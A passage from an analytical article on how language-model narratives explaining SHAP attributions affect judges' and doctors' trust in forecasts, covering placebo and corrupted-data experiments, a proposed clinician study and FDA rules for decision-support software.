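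The first two tasks were also poorly suited to showing a benefit. There were four categories of error, and 29 of the 60 weeks fell into the "medium" category. A judge that always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time, which is better than either language model's average with any combination of information. SHAP values explain how the model arrived at its forecast but contain little about how wrong the forecast is, so even a perfect account of them may not help a judge estimate the error. Predicting how the forecast will change is a fairer test of whether a reader understands the model, and the narrative did slightly better on that task.

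In the placebo experiment, some judges saw a narrative written for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, about the same as judges who saw the correct narrative or no narrative. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the correct one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raises confidence, whatever the text's content.

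The evidence for this is weak. The increase with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The increase with the right one was significant, but the same comparison in the first task showed no significant difference. The placebo was also a fluent account of the same household's consumption in another week, with many of the same features, rather than empty text. The experiment does suggest that the judges either didn't check the narrative against the SHAP values in front of them or didn't mind that the two didn't match.

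### An accurate narrative of bad data

The last task had the clearest result. Lukassen and colleagues altered the past consumption figures that the forecasting model used, making them too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. They then reran the model, computed new SHAP values and had new narratives written. The narratives described the new attributions, but the forecasts were unreliable because the data were false. Judges without a narrative called 30% of these forecasts unreliable, compared with only 15% for judges with one.

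The two language models that wrote the narratives have surely learned that households use more electricity in winter. Lukassen and colleagues expected that a narrator might point out the odd figures, but the models explained them as if they made sense. Narrators do something similar when asked to give a reason for a counterintuitive attribution.

One can ask whether the narratives made the judges worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones, or simply less inclined to call any forecast unreliable. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called *d′*:

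$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Without narratives, the judges flagged 30% of the unreliable forecasts and mistakenly flagged 5% of the reliable ones. With narratives, they flagged 15% and 1.7%. In both cases *d′*, the difference between the two shares after each is converted to a position on the normal curve, is about 1.1, so the judges could tell the forecasts apart about equally well. The narratives seem to have made them more willing to accept all forecasts, reliable or not. This estimate is rough because the judges flagged only ten reliable forecasts in total.

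Whichever explanation is right, a doctor who behaved like these judges would catch only half as many unreliable estimates with a narrative as without one. But the remedy may depend on the explanation. If the narrative mainly encourages readers to accept the estimate, a separate warning could counteract it. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that software should compare the inputs with the training data and show any warning before the narrative. For example, it might display "This patient's blood urea is outside the range of the training data" above the text. This check doesn't depend on the language model detecting the problem.

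Whether people would behave like these judges is unknown. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would influence people even more, but language models could be more trusting than people for other reasons. For example, the judges had only the data in the prompt, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see that a recorded blood pressure of 40 must be a mistake.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have had clinicians read faithful and unfaithful narratives of the same prediction. Xu and colleagues compared explanations of good and bad medical quality, but a medically excellent explanation can still misdescribe the classifier. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how the format of language-model explanations, rather than their faithfulness, affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy. It is therefore unknown how much harm results in practice when a narrative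 reverses the sign of a feature's attribution.

A simple experiment could use the patient with asthma and pneumonia whose estimated risk was 18%, just below the hospital's alert threshold of 20%. Doctors would first read her record and decide whether to admit her. Each doctor would then see the estimate alone, with a narrative stating that asthma lowered it by 4 points, or with the same narrative but "raised" instead of "lowered". They would then decide again.

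If faithful narratives are useful, doctors who read that asthma lowered the estimate should distrust the 18% and admit the patient more often. If they instead dismiss the sentence as a computer error, or conclude that asthma protects her, the faithful narrative has failed too. Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% of doctors admitting her would require about 95 doctors for each version, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power.

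They would also need cases where an unusual attribution is justified. Otherwise a doctor could do well by distrusting the model whenever the narrative surprised her. Some narratives should describe ordinary attributions, because doctors in a hospital would mostly see those and might stop reading carefully after the first fifty.

### Independent review and the FDA

The effect of a narrative on doctors also matters legally. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

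The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or signals from devices such as an ECG, however good its explanations are, so the skin classifier and CLARITY-AI would not qualify. Software that gives recommendations to patients is excluded too. The review condition matters most for software that works from ordinary records, such as age, laboratory results and diagnoses.

The FDA's guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the algorithm works, what data it was built on and how well it performed in clinical tests. It also recommends that the software show the health care professional relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. A narrator seems well suited to some of this, because it can explain the reasons for a score in words that a busy doctor understands.

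An unfaithful narrative undermines a doctor's review without making it look less thorough. Suppose the narrative for the pneumonia patient says that asthma raised model A's estimate. The doctor finds asthma in the record, and the claim agrees with her medical knowledge, so she accepts the estimate. But model A didn't use that reasoning, so she is relying on an estimate that she wrongly believes she has verified.

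A developer could reasonably argue that, when software applies a published guideline, the doctor needs the medical basis for the recommendation rather than an explanation of the model's arithmetic, because the guideline is that basis and the doctor can read it. A gradient-boosted tree's estimate of 21% has no such source. The language model wrote the medical argument that appears beside the estimate, and it could have written an equally convincing one for an estimate of 5%.

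Even a faithful narrative supports only part of the review. The doctor can learn from it that age raised the estimate by 7 points, but she can't judge whether 7 is the right number for a woman of 79 without evidence that the model's estimates were accurate for similar patients. This is why the guidance also calls for the results of clinical tests. The narrative does let her notice that the model treated asthma as a good sign, never received the result of this morning's blood test, or counted a missing value as a risk. She can then set the estimate aside and use her own judgement.
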